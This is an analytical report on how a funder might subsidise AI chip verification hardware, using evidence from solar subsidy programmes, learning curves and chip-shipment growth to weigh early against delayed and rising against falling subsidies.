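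An expected subsidy, like an expected price fall, gives buyers a reason to wait. If the funder offers the five-year company $325 today and the company believes the offer will stand, waiting two years becomes worth $488 instead of $225. The company will buy on the same date as it would have without the subsidy, and the funder will have paid $325 without bringing the purchase forward. A permanent flat subsidy would have to reach about $2,760, more than the price of the module, for the company to prefer buying today.

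An expected legal requirement has the opposite effect. Suppose A expects a law to force it to install modules in two years and plans to keep its chips in service, so it can no longer avoid the expense. Buying in two years would leave it $633 worse off in today's money, while buying now would leave it $1,700 worse off, so a subsidy of $1,067 is enough to bring the purchase forward. A credible threat of regulation would save the funder over a third of the subsidy, but only for buyers who would otherwise never have bought.

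### Evidence that buyers look ahead

The best evidence comes from households that bought solar panels, which, like AI verification hardware, are durable, expensive and subject to falling prices. Langer and Lemoine studied California's solar subsidy programme, which cut its payments in announced steps. In the two months before a cut, weekly applications were about 35% higher than they would otherwise have been. Households may have learned of the cuts from installers, who had an incentive to tell them, but the effect on sales is the same.

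A rush before an announced deadline shows only that buyers respond to published dates. Price falls are harder to foresee, so Langer and Lemoine also looked at clues about future panel prices. For a given panel price, households applied more often when silicon, a raw material for panels, was expensive, which suggested that panels would soon cost more. They applied less often when exchange-rate movements suggested that Chinese panels would soon cost less. This is closer to the behaviour that would trouble a seller of verification modules, whose buyers might wait for prices to fall.

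Souyris, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems*, tested whether households look ahead by comparing models' forecasts of solar adoption. They fitted several models to household records from Austin, Texas, up to early 2012, then used each to forecast the next five quarters. A model in which households weigh adopting now against adopting later, and anticipate what their neighbours will do, was off by an average of about 32 adopters. A model with the same factors but short-sighted households was off by 78, and one in which households foresaw costs but not their neighbours' purchases was off by 48.

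That is a large difference, but foresight may not explain all of it. A purely statistical model that allowed for neighbours and changes over time, but included no forward-looking choice, was off by 41, less than the third model. The test was also short, covering five quarters in one city. The result makes it hard to defend the assumption that buyers ignore the future, but it doesn't show exactly how far ahead they look.

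Companies also appear to consider future improvements in deciding when to buy. *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) modelled firms that expect the best current technology to improve, and found empirical support for economist Nathan Rosenberg's earlier argument that expectations about the timing and importance of future improvements strongly influence buyers. This is the most relevant evidence on the kind of buyer a verification funder will face, but it is more than thirty years old.

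### What foresight costs a funder

Langer and Lemoine used their estimates of how much Californian households valued solar to simulate four versions of the programme, varying whether households looked ahead and whether the technology improved. In each version, the state had to get 0.68% of households to adopt within 41 months and chose the subsidy path that served it best.

| Households | Spending if technology stands still | Spending if technology improves | Saving from improvement |
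| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted | $495 million | $24 million | 95% |
| Forward-looking | $514 million | $120 million | 77% |

Foresight raised spending by only 4% when the technology did not improve, but fivefold, from $24 million to $120 million, when it did. The state could no longer keep nearly all of the benefit of falling costs, because it had to pay households that knew about the coming improvements enough to make up for not waiting. Technical progress still made the programme much cheaper, with or without foresight.

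The fivefold figure is large partly because it starts from a small number. As the technology improved, 0.62% of short-sighted households would have adopted without a subsidy, which is almost the whole target, compared with 0.45% of forward-looking ones. The state was therefore paying for only the last few adopters when households were short-sighted, but for a third of all adopters when they were forward-looking. Langer and Lemoine report that a target of 1.5% gave qualitatively similar results, so the direction seems solid, but a funder shouldn't apply the multiple of five to verification hardware. If hardly anyone would install the modules unaided, most of the subsidy will go on covering the difference between what they cost and what they are worth to buyers, and buyers' foresight will raise the total by a smaller proportion.

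The simulations also assume that households know the whole subsidy schedule and discount the future at about 12% a year. Langer and Lemoine took that rate from other research, because researchers usually cannot estimate how patient people are from data on when they buy.

### How much buyers discount later benefits

*Subsidies and Time Discounting in New Technology Adoption* (De Groote and Verboven, 2018) estimates the rate using an unusual solar subsidy in Flanders, the northern part of Belgium. The government provided most of the subsidy by guaranteeing households a price for the electricity their panels produced, rather than paying them at installation. In 2006 the guaranteed price was €450 per megawatt-hour for 20 years. By the end of 2012 new adopters got €90 for 10 years. Because these payments changed sharply while the purchase price moved separately, De Groote and Verboven could estimate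 how many euros of future income it took to offset one euro of immediate cost.

Households behaved as though they faced a real interest rate of 15%, when the market rate was about 3%, so they would pay only about €0.50 upfront for €1 of discounted future benefits. The government could have borrowed at 3% and paid households upfront what they thought the later payments were worth. This would have achieved the same adoption for €1.87 billion instead of €3.79 billion.

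De Groote and Verboven checked several explanations for the high discount rate. Wear could explain it only if panels lasted five years or less, which is unrealistic. Distrust of the government fits better. If households expected the guaranteed payments to stop after five years, the estimated rate would come close to the market rate. It would also do so if households nearly ignored all benefits after the panels had paid for themselves. De Groote and Verboven could not distinguish distrust from short-sightedness. Either is a reason for a funder to pay upfront, because a promise of later payment will do little to persuade a buyer who discounts it heavily.

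The saving from paying upfront would probably be smaller for AI hardware. Suppose a funder who can borrow at 3% promises five equal yearly payments, starting now, to a company that discounts at 15%. The company values them at about 82% of what they cost the funder, so paying upfront would save about 18%. The saving in Flanders was half, because the payments there were spread over twenty years rather than five. A funder who pays everything at the start also could not withhold payments if the owner later disconnected the module, a problem that hardly arises with solar panels.

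Heavy discounting also has two opposing effects on when a company buys. It lowers the value of waiting, which encourages buying now, but it also lowers the value of the module, so the company may need a larger subsidy. In the five-year retrofit example, where service is worth $464 a year, a company that discounts at 3% values the module at $2,189. That is more than the module costs, but the company still prefers to wait a year for the lower price and needs a subsidy of about $177 to buy now. At 15%, waiting is worth only half as much, but the module is worth just $1,789, so the company needs about $391.

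The Flemish evidence is much stronger on how buyers value future benefits than on how willing they are to wait. De Groote and Verboven estimated a separate discount factor for the option of adopting later. It was far lower than the one for future benefits, but so imprecise that they could not rule out that the two were equal. The 15% is therefore not a measurement of how long people will wait for a cheaper panel.

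### What nobody knows about cloud firms

No study in this literature measures what cloud companies expect a verification module to cost. Even the solar studies do not ask households what they expect. Souyris and colleagues assume that households project next quarter's net cost from the past trend, a fall of about 6% a year. Cloud companies negotiate directly with chipmakers, so they may know much more than they could learn from past trends. Or they may assume that modules will get cheaper as fast as computing does, though there is no good evidence for this.

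Their discount rates are no easier to guess. De Groote and Verboven suggested that commercial solar buyers might have a lower rate than households, but left them for later research. A funder cannot reliably infer a company's rate from what it pays to borrow, because Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, found that the returns firms require on their investments follow their cost of capital only loosely. According to NBER's *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, which summarises their work, a firm moves its discount rate by 0.25 percentage points for every one-point change in its cost of capital, and by only about 0.6 points even after twelve years or more. Gormsen and Huber took their figures from what executives told investors on conference calls. A funder could search the calls of listed cloud companies in the same way, though a company may not apply the return it requires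 on a new data centre to a security module that earns it nothing.

Solar also differs in having many small buyers, so Langer and Lemoine could treat each household as too small to affect the subsidy. A handful of companies own a large share of the world's AI chips, and any of them might hold back to get a better offer, whatever price change it expects. The value of waiting in the rule would then include the chance of a more generous subsidy, which depends on how badly the funder needs that company to take part.

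## What an early unit is worth

When a cloud company holds out for a bigger subsidy, the funder must decide how much an early purchase is worth. The company with the five-year retrofit would have bought its module after two years without a subsidy and needed $325 to buy it immediately, so the funder would pay about $163 for each extra year of checking on one chip.

That money certainly buys the funder the extra years of protection. Depending on the case, an early unit may also improve coverage of the chips in use later, lower the price for later buyers, or keep open an option that would otherwise expire. Bringing this retrofit forward does not improve coverage after the second year, because the company would have had its module by then.

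### Protection during the extra year

Checking protects people only in years when there is a rule to check. Export rules are already in force, so a location check that starts in 2027 is useful that year. Limits on training would come later. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort, so a guarantee processor installed before then would have no agreement to support.

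Suppose a year of checking on one chip is worth $300 to the rest of the world, which is the $1,500 benefit of operator A's module spread over five years. If checking has value only while an agreement is in force, and there is a 10% chance of that during the extra years, each extra year is worth $30. The chance would have to exceed 54% to justify paying $163 per extra year.

Two things make an early unit more valuable. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, points out that governments can mandate built-in features without using them immediately. Once the features are in place, a government could respond quickly to a new danger. The hardware may also make an agreement more likely. Harack and colleagues give the example of missile verification late in the Cold War, when new methods widened the range of realistic deals and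 eventually made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. This supports a programme big enough to change what negotiators think they can check, but it is hard to assign a share of that benefit to any single module.

### Coverage of the chips in use later

An owner who wants to break a rule can move the work to chips that have no module, so the value of one module depends on how many other chips have one. Built-in hardware spreads only as fast as new chips do. Suppose the computing power that makers ship each year is k times the previous year's, and nobody retires any chips. If this year's shipments are 1, last year's were 1/k, the year before's 1/k², and so on. The last n years then account for this share of the total:

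1 - k^-n

| Yearly growth in shipments (k) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 33% | 56% | 70% | 80% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 94% |
| 2.5 | 60% | 84% | 94% | 97% |

In late October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. If growth continues at 2.5-fold a year, a rule that starts today would cover 84% of the world's AI computing power in two years.

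The formula fits recent history fairly well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that 2.7 times as much computing power was added in 2025 as in 2024. At that growth rate, the formula gives a one-year share of 63%. The total stock tripled that year, so the true share was about 67%. The assumption about retirement also makes little difference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the last two years of shipments would be a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted for ever.

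These are shares of computing power. The share of chips rises more slowly than the share of computing power because each generation is faster. Epoch's hub page, *AI chips*, reports that shipments of Google's chips through its supplier Broadcom rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, while their computing power doubled. So a funder who pays per chip covers more computing with each module every year.

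Fast growth seems to make delay matter little. To see how little, we can start from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch thinks buyers had acquired by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is an amount of hardware with the same peak computing speed as one H100.) We can then project shipments forward with a growth factor that either stays at 2.5 until 2030 or drops to 1.5 from 2028. These projections are illustrations, not forecasts.

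| All new chips carry the hardware from | Covered at end of 2030, growth stays at 2.5 | Left out | Covered at end of 2030, growth drops to 1.5 | Left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2028 | 94% | 137 million | 81% | 137 million |
| January 2029 | 84% | 345 million | 64% | 262 million |
| January 2030 | 60% | 866 million | 39% | 449 million |

Petrie and Aarne argued that flexHEGs would probably have to be in use at scale by 2027 or sooner, because companies plan to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030 and may still be developing AI on the same hardware afterwards. IFP similarly expects the data centres of the next few years to hold most of the AI hardware of the future. If computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, that would not be true of chips sold up to the end of 2027, which would make up only 6% of the total three years later. Their share would be larger if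 growth slowed, and the sharper the slowdown, the more a missed year would matter.

There are reasons to expect a slowdown at some point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a chip factory typically takes three to five years to build, but that production limits are unlikely to stop the largest AI models from growing at current rates before 2030 if investment holds up. Epoch puts yearly spending on AI infrastructure at close to $1 trillion and doubts that it can keep rising at recent rates unless the whole economy grows faster. A funder who postpones a subsidy because they expect growth to close the gap is assuming that the boom will last.

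### Why a high percentage may not be enough

The objection to measuring coverage in percentages is that even a small unguarded share can contain many working chips. If 99% of computing power were covered at the end of 2030 in the fast-growth case, the remaining 1% would be about 22 million H100-equivalents, more than the world had bought by the end of 2025. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million then.

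Those chips would also become more useful as methods improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the efficiency of training methods improves about threefold a year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. A fixed stock of unguarded chips can therefore train better models over time, even as it falls further behind the largest clusters.

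How much old unguarded chips matter depends on the purpose of the agreement. They matter less every year if states want to stop anyone from secretly overtaking the leaders. If states want to stop anyone from building a model above a fixed level of danger, the chips matter more every year, and coverage has to be nearly complete.

Hiding the chips in small groups makes the problem worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a training run on 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centres of 5,000 each. Even if this cost 30% more than using one site, a state that wanted to cheat could easily afford it. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that such splitting will work with little loss, and conclude that verification must reach small data centres too.

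If an agreement needs, say, 95% coverage, the value of early units is no longer proportional to their number. A programme that stops at 80% may help enforce export rules without making the agreement possible. A related pattern appears in the economics of internet services. *Facilitating adoption of Internet technologies and services with externalities via cost subsidization* (Weber, 2016) models a service that each user values more as others join. In the model, adoption shrinks back towards nothing unless it passes a certain level, after which it grows to nearly everyone without help and the provider can withdraw the subsidy.

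Only part of this applies to verification hardware. The hardware may well be worth little below some level of coverage. But a data-centre owner gains almost nothing when a rival's chips become checkable, so adoption probably won't rise from 60% to 95% on its own. That would take a legal requirement or continued subsidy.

The formula can also be solved for the time needed to reach a target share. At a growth rate of 2.5, built-in hardware reaches 95% of computing power in 3.3 years and 99% in 5 years. At 1.5, it takes 7.4 and 11.4 years. If the funder starts a year later, the target is reached a year later, however fast shipments grow. Fast growth can make up the lost share by some distant date, but the agreement still can't start until a year later.

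Retrofits can shorten the wait by extending coverage to old chips. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, up from 63% in early 2024, so five negotiations could reach most of the stock. The other 29%, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, is harder to retrofit, partly because the chips must first be found. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists tracking existing chips, including their resale, among the work that governments should start early. A sales record costs little to keep now and may be impossible to reconstruct in 2031, so tracking deserves early funding more than most of the hardware does.

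### What later buyers save

An early order may also make later modules cheaper, if the cost falls along an experience curve as the factory makes more of them. Suppose a factory's next four modules will cost $10, $8, $7 and $6 in that order, and three customers plan to buy one each. They will pay $25 altogether. If a funder adds a fourth customer ahead of them, that customer pays $10 and the other three pay $21 instead of $25. The total rises to $31, so the extra module adds only $6.

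The same reasoning holds for a longer queue. An extra early unit saves later buyers, together, the difference between today's cost and the cost at the end. In the earlier example, the 10,000th module cost $1,000 and the 160,000th cost $410, so one more module at the start saves later buyers $590. Spread over 150,000 buyers, that is an average of less than half a cent each.

The economist Michael Spence reached the equivalent result for a single firm in a 1981 article, *The Learning Curve and Competition*. A firm that does not discount the future should base its output today on the cost of the last unit it will ever make. In the example, the firm should treat a module that costs $1,000 as though it cost $410.

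The $590 is close to an upper limit for this example:

- Savings that arrive later are worth less. If output doubles every year and a dollar next year is worth $0.90 today, the $590 shrinks to about $500.
- Later sales have to happen. If the programme stops after one more doubling of output, the extra unit saves later buyers only $200.
- Practice has to be the cause of the fall. If the true learning rate is 11% and outside causes account for the rest of the fall, the extra unit saves later buyers about $310.
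- If standard parts make up 80% of the cost and do not get cheaper, the saving is only $118.

The calculation also assumes that the early unit is additional, meaning it would not have been bought without the subsidy. A subsidy that only brings a purchase forward, as with the five-year company, does not change the total number of modules or, without discounting, the total bill. The company pays more than it would have later, and the buyers after it save exactly that amount between them. When the price falls entirely through practice, buying early therefore neither saves nor costs buyers money as a group. This matters to the funder because the expected price fall is then no reason for the group to wait, even though each buyer would rather someone else went first.

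A subsidy is justified only by the part of the gain that the maker cannot keep. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of total AI computing power, with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest. If all designers learned from one another's modules and Nvidia made 60% of the later ones, Nvidia would receive about $354 of the $590 through lower costs, and the other designers would receive $236. If each designer learned only from its own production, none of the gain would reach its rivals. Nvidia might pass some of its savings on to customers, but it would still have its own reason to start early if it expected to sell modules for years.

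Even the $236 is only about a third of the $700 that operator A needed, so learning alone is unlikely to justify a subsidy. Learning is a stronger reason to subsidise when small independent firms make the retrofits, since none of them can expect to make most of the later units. An open design also strengthens the case, because other firms can use what one firm learns in its factory. A funder who intends to pay for most of the later modules can count the whole saving, since it will reduce the funder's own bill.

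Makers also learn from early units whether the hardware survives an attack. CNAS suggests starting with a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features on existing AI chips. This takes few units, because good attackers with a hundred modules will find most of the weaknesses they would find with a hundred thousand.

### How long the hardware takes

The option to require built-in hardware may expire. Published estimates of the time needed to prepare it differ, partly because they cover different things.

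| Source and type of hardware | Time needed | Finished, if work starts in January 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, retrofits | 1 to 3 years before they are ready | 2028 to early 2030 |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, new chips | 2 to 5 years, including spread through the stock | 2029 to early 2032 |
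| Petrie and Aarne, built-in flexHEG | 3.7 to 7.9 years, including spread | Late 2030 to late 2034 |
| CNAS and Ansari, on-chip mechanisms | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years of deployment | Mid-2032 to end of 2034 |

The development figure in the last row comes from CNAS, which estimated how long leading firms would need to make the hardware secure enough against tampering. Ansari cites the same research for the four years of deployment. Four years is reasonable at current growth, since shipments over that period would cover 97% of computing power. If growth fell to 1.5 times a year, they would cover only 80%, and deployment would take longer than any estimate in the table.

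CNAS published its estimate in January 2024. If the leading firms had started then, even a four-year development programme would be nearly finished. Each year that nobody starts, the date in the table moves a year later.

### Whether the window is closing

Ansari's case for urgency rests on the concentration of chipmaking, which he expects to end between about 2032 and 2036. TSMC of Taiwan dominates the most advanced production, and Samsung and Intel are the only other producers. Once buyers can get comparable chips elsewhere, a requirement on these companies will just send customers to other suppliers.

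Evidence on chip supply suggests that the earlier date is pessimistic. According to Epoch's *AI chips*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. Chip factories take so long to build that most plants that could break this concentration by 2032 would have to be under construction by 2029. However, experts disagree about how far behind Chinese chipmaking is, and a strict requirement could shorten the window. Ansari reports a game-theoretic model in which overly severe export controls speed up the rival's innovation.

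Ansari also counts distributed training and more efficient algorithms among the forces closing the window. Both weaken any scheme that relies on finding a few very large clusters. But a processor attached to each chip can check that chip wherever it is, so the spread of distributed training makes wide chip-level coverage more useful, provided that the coverage includes small sites.

We can roughly estimate how much a delay might reduce the chance of finishing before the window closes. Suppose the window is equally likely to close at any time from the start of 2032 to the end of 2036. Suppose also that work starting in January 2027 is equally likely to finish at any time from mid-2032 to the end of 2034, independently of when the window closes. That work then has a 65% chance of finishing in time. Starting a year later cuts the chance to 45%, and starting two years later cuts it to 25%.

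This assumes that the chipmakers' dominance has to last until deployment is complete. If it only has to last until the hardware is ready to go into new chips, work that starts in January 2027 is certain to finish in time under these assumptions, and work that starts two years later still has a 96% chance. The dominance probably has to last until some point between the two. Governments can require the hardware as soon as it is ready, but buyers must still have no other supplier while the covered chips accumulate. The window is therefore a weaker reason to spend in 2027 than Ansari suggests, though it is a strong one for an agreement that needs 95% coverage.

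### Waiting for a better design

Starting early could also mean filling data centres with hardware that doesn't work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that mechanisms on the AI chip itself will probably have irreparable flaws unless there is a major effort, which might extend to replacing millions of chips. One reason is that the same chip must do the AI work and check it. The paper suggests first using methods that are closer to ready, and putting the checking on separate hardware that can specialise in security. This caution has precedent, as researchers have found many weaknesses in SGX, a security technology that Intel introduced in 2015 to protect data in use.

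IFP proposes making the guarantee processor's software updatable, so that makers can fix errors and change the rules after installation. Updates can't fix a weak enclosure or a flawed circuit, and Ansari notes that owners have to replace the hardware if an encryption method built into it becomes obsolete.

For retrofits, waiting can easily be better. Suppose this year's design has a 60% chance of withstanding serious attack and next year's has a 90% chance. On a chip with five years left, installing a module now gives an expected 3 years of sound checking, while installing the better design next year gives 3.6 years. Buying now would make sense only if this year's design had at least a 72% chance of withstanding attack.

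Built-in hardware is harder to judge, because chips sold during the year of waiting will never get it. Suppose shipments are 1 unit this year and 2.5 next year. If makers can switch to the better design after a year, starting now gives (1 × 0.6) + (2.5 × 0.9) = 2.85 units of sound coverage, against 2.25 for waiting. If redesigning takes too long and the weaker design stays in both years' chips, starting now gives only 2.1, so waiting is better. But if shipments grow by only half each year, starting now is better even with the weaker design in both years' chips, by 1.5 to 1.35. These averages overstate the value of starting early, because a flaw in a design affects every chip that has it and could suddenly take coverage below what an agreement needs.

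CNAS proposes a staged approach that avoids some of this risk. Firmware could first tie exported chips to the terms of their export licences, the next hardware could show signs of tampering, and later generations could move towards resisting it. Ansari argues that evidence of tampering is the right standard for a treaty, since even a state with specialised laboratories could not plausibly open thousands of chips one by one, and inspectors need only find traces on some of them. A funder who holds out for a perfectly tamper-proof chip may therefore want more security than an agreement requires. Buying in bulk before anyone has tried hard to break the design is a more expensive mistake than waiting, because a hundred modules and a prize for breaking them would have exposed the flaw for far less.

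## Choosing a rising, flat or falling subsidy

Once a design has withstood attempts to break it, a funder can start subsidising units and must decide how much to offer per unit each year. A rising subsidy saves money on buyers who need little help, while a falling one brings protection sooner and gives buyers less reason to wait for a better offer. A flat subsidy is the easiest to explain and may cost very little extra. In simulations of the best-studied case, rooftop solar in California, the ideal path saved only 2–8% compared with a flat subsidy.

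### The funder's problem

Langer and Lemoine give the funder a target and a deadline: a set number of buyers must have adopted the technology by the end of the programme. At the start, the funder announces the subsidy for every year and then keeps to it. The funder knows how much buyers differ in what the technology is worth to them, but not which buyer has which value, so everyone who buys in the same year gets the same amount. The funder chooses the yearly subsidies that make this sum as large as possible:

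sum over all years t of [V(Qt) - G(st × nt)] / (1 + r)^t

Here Qt is the number of buyers who have adopted so far, and V is the benefit the funder gets from them each year. Each of the year's nt new buyers receives a subsidy of st, so the year's spending is st × nt. G measures how much the funder dislikes that spending, and r is the funder's discount rate.

G, the cost the funder assigns to its spending, rises faster than spending does, so the funder would rather spend $10 million in each of two years than $20 million in one. Langer and Lemoine suggest several reasons, including politics, the growing economic damage of higher taxes, and the work of processing many applications at once. California collected the money gradually through electricity bills, so it had to spread its spending. If a funder puts no value on early adoption and considers every dollar equally costly, its problem is to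 reach the target as cheaply as possible. A funder with a fixed budget instead of a fixed target faces almost the same problem.

### A hundred buyers over two years

Suppose 100 buyers could each use one module, and the funder has two years to equip them all. Fifty buyers would need a $100 subsidy to buy today, and the other fifty would need $400. These figures are invented, and for now the funder does not discount the future.

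If buyers ignore the future, the funder can offer $100 this year and $400 next year, spending $5,000 and then $20,000, or $25,000 in total. Offering everyone $400 today would cost $40,000, so making the reluctant half wait a year saves $300 per reluctant buyer.

The plan fails if buyers look ahead. A willing buyer who waits will receive $300 more than they need, which is worth $270 today at a discount factor of 0.9. The funder must therefore offer that buyer $370 this year, and the total rises to $38,500. Delaying half the modules then saves only $30 per delayed module, and few funders who care about protection would accept the delay for that saving.

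Now suppose the cost of a module will fall by $200 next year whatever the funder does. The reluctant buyers will then need a subsidy of only $200. The willing buyers would come out $100 ahead by buying next year without a subsidy, or $300 ahead with it, so they still need $370 to buy today. The subsidy is therefore $370 this year and $200 next year, at a total cost of $28,500.

| Buyers | Cost stays the same | Cost falls by $200 |
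| --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted | $100, then $400: $25,000 | $100, then $200: $15,000 |
| Forward-looking | $370, then $400: $38,500 | $370, then $200: $28,500 |

Buyers' foresight adds $13,500 to the funder's spending in both columns, but the subsidy falls over time only when buyers look ahead and the module's cost is dropping. Of the $370 paid to a willing buyer today, $100 covers the buyer's shortfall, $90 makes up for missing next year's cheaper module, and $180 makes up for missing next year's subsidy. The reluctant buyers therefore cost the funder $10,000 directly and another $9,000 in higher payments to the willing buyers.

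The funder could also pay nothing this year. All 100 buyers would then buy next year with a $200 subsidy, for $20,000 in total, but the 50 willing buyers would get their modules a year later. Equipping those 50 this year costs an extra $8,500, or $170 each. The funder could instead offer $400 now and nothing later, which equips all 100 buyers this year for $40,000. Equipping the 50 reluctant buyers a year earlier costs another $230 each.

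The right path therefore depends on what a year of checking is worth per module. Below $170 the funder should wait, between $170 and $230 the falling path is best, and above $230 the funder should pay for everything now. At the earlier figure of $300 for a year of checking under an agreement, the funder should spend money this year only if the chance of an agreement in the coming year exceeds 57%, and should equip everyone only if it exceeds 77%.

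### What pushes the subsidy up or down

Langer and Lemoine derive a condition for how the ideal subsidy changes over time, with a separate term for each influence on it. If the funder minds every dollar equally and purchases don't lower the cost, the condition simplifies to

s' = r × s - V' + d × M / f

Here s' is the yearly change in the subsidy, V' is the value of having one more buyer equipped for a year, and d is the buyers' discount rate. M is the number of past buyers, with older purchases counting for less if buyers are more impatient than the funder, and f is the number of extra buyers that one more dollar of subsidy would attract.

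The term r × s reflects the funder's impatience. Delaying a $300 payment by a year saves $15 at a 5% discount rate, so an impatient funder tends to let the subsidy rise. If the funder in the example discounted next year's spending by 10%, early adoption would cost $190 per buyer instead of $170.

By contrast, the value of early adoption, V', is a reason to lower the subsidy over time, because each year of delay loses a year of service. With a 10% chance of an agreement, a year of checking is worth $30, and V' and impatience together make a $300 subsidy fall by $15 a year. If the agreement is certain to be in force, they make it fall by $285 a year, which means paying nearly all of it at the start.

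The last term comes from price discrimination, which means charging buyers different prices according to what they are willing to pay. The funder can't do this within a year, but can do it over time by starting with a low subsidy and raising it once the buyers who would accept the low one have bought. With short-sighted buyers the last term becomes n / f, where n is the number buying this year and f is the number of extra buyers an additional dollar would bring in. If n is 100 and f is 0.5, this term pushes the subsidy up by $200 a year.

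Forward-looking buyers remove most of that push. If the funder raises next year's subsidy by a dollar, it also has to pay this year's buyers almost a dollar more, or they will wait. M starts at zero, so at first there is no gain from price discrimination. In the same example, with buyers discounting at about 10.5%, the push is about $20 a year after the first year.

How much a funder could save by starting with a low subsidy depends on how many buyers are inframarginal, meaning they would buy with less than the full subsidy. Langer and Lemoine cite a Mexican energy-efficiency programme in which more than 65% of households were inframarginal and about half of the adopters would have taken part without a subsidy. They also cite a study that found most Canadians who received a hybrid car rebate were inframarginal. Where nearly every buyer needs the full subsidy, starting low saves almost nothing.

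A funder who dislikes large yearly bills will usually prefer a falling subsidy when technology is improving. More buyers adopt each year as the price drops, so spending would grow under a flat subsidy. In the 100-buyer example with a falling cost, if every dollar above $15,000 in one year counts double, waiting counts as $25,000 and the falling path as $32,000. Early adoption then costs $140 per buyer, compared with $170 without the double counting. If sales were shrinking, the same funder would usually prefer a rising subsidy.

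Learning also favours a falling subsidy, because early purchases make later ones cheaper. If more than $85 of the $200 fall in the example depends on 50 buyers adopting this year, the falling path costs less than waiting, even for a funder who puts no value on the extra year. But this condition is hard to meet. With a 20% learning rate, those 50 purchases would have to double cumulative output to cut the cost of a $1,000 module by $200.

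When costs fall for reasons unrelated to the subsidy, the decline can favour either a rising or a falling subsidy. It creates more inframarginal buyers, who would buy even with a smaller subsidy, and this strengthens the case for starting low. It also makes sales grow, which strengthens the case for spreading the spending, and makes later adoption easier to obtain, which weakens the effect of impatience. Langer and Lemoine treat the net effect as an empirical question and tried to answer it for California.

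### California's falling subsidy

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state regulator that ran the California Solar Initiative, tied its announced subsidy cuts to the amount of solar installed rather than to fixed dates. The rate would drop once customers had installed 70 megawatts in the second step, and again after another 100 megawatts (CPUC 2007). The household rate fell from $2.50 a watt in 2007 to zero. Over the same period, the cost of a system before subsidy fell from around $9 a watt to around $4.

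CPUC also planned to cut the yearly budget, from $350 million in 2007 to $100 million at the end, because it expected technology to improve and costs to fall. According to PR Newswire's *Successful "California Solar Initiative" Rebate Program Nearly Complete*, the programme had a $2.2 billion budget and a goal of 1,940 megawatts by the end of 2016. Customers had installed nearly 1,500 megawatts when the rebates were almost finished. Langer and Lemoine report that the state spent $2.2 billion and obtained 1,940 megawatts, but those figures look like the plan rather than the result.

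Much of the money went to people who would have bought panels anyway. Langer and Lemoine estimate that installations would have been 60% lower without the subsidy, so about 40% did not depend on it. An earlier study with a simpler method estimated that they would have been 53% lower.

Langer and Lemoine then worked out which subsidy path would have reached the state's adoption target best.

| Households | Technology | Subsidy at the start, per watt | Subsidy at the end, per watt | Saving compared with a flat subsidy |
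| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted | Standing still | $3.60 | $5.60 | 3.4% |
| Short-sighted | Improving | $0 | $0.60 | 7.8% |
| Forward-looking | Standing still | $3.80 | $5.70 | 2.9% |
| Forward-looking | Improving | $0.60 | $1.50 | 1.9% |

The ideal subsidy rises in all four cases, while California's fell to zero. In the last row, the most realistic case, the rising subsidy saves only 1.9% compared with a flat one that reaches the same target. The level of the subsidy matters far more than whether it rises or stays flat. With forward-looking households, technical progress cuts the ideal starting subsidy from $3.80 to $0.60 a watt, so a funder who badly misjudges the cost trend will waste much more than one who chooses a flat subsidy over a rising one.

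Langer and Lemoine also looked for assumptions that would justify a falling subsidy. Making costs fall twice as fast did not change the shape of the subsidy path. The path became nearly flat when they assumed that Californian purchases caused the whole fall in cost, which is extreme because manufacturers sell panels worldwide. When they also assumed that neighbours' purchases caused all the growth in households' liking for solar, the subsidy fell, but much more slowly than California's actual subsidy did.

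Changes in the funder's preferences had a larger effect. The subsidy path fell over time when the funder disliked high yearly spending much more, or when solar electricity was worth ten times as much to the funder as published estimates suggest. Halving the funder's discount rate moved the path in the same direction, but less. Only a fiftyfold increase in the value of solar electricity produced a path as steep as California's.

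The cases with a higher value were also the only ones in which the programme was worth running by the funder's own measure. In the others, meeting the target cost the funder more than it was worth. A verification funder whose estimates lead to a rising subsidy should therefore check whether the target is worth meeting. A funder who is sure that every year of checking is valuable will usually end up with a falling subsidy.

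### Why other models give different paths

Most earlier work favoured a falling subsidy. In *Optimal Price Subsidy Policy for Accelerating the Diffusion Of Innovation*, Kalish and Lilien (1983) found that, under conditions a new technology should normally meet before it goes on sale, the subsidy should never rise. Buyers in their model respond only to today's price, and early sales increase later ones through word of mouth and lower costs. A funder who wants as many units as possible sold by a fixed date should therefore encourage early sales. Langer and Lemoine note that Kalish and Lilien did mention in their conclusion that wanting to avoid subsidising buyers who value the technology highly could justify a rising subsidy.

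Sadana and Zaccour (2024), in *Subsidizing a New Technology*, relay the criticism that aiming to sell the most units by a set date can be very expensive and may not bring the price down after the programme ends. The criticism also applies to verification hardware, because the number of modules matters less than which chips they guard.

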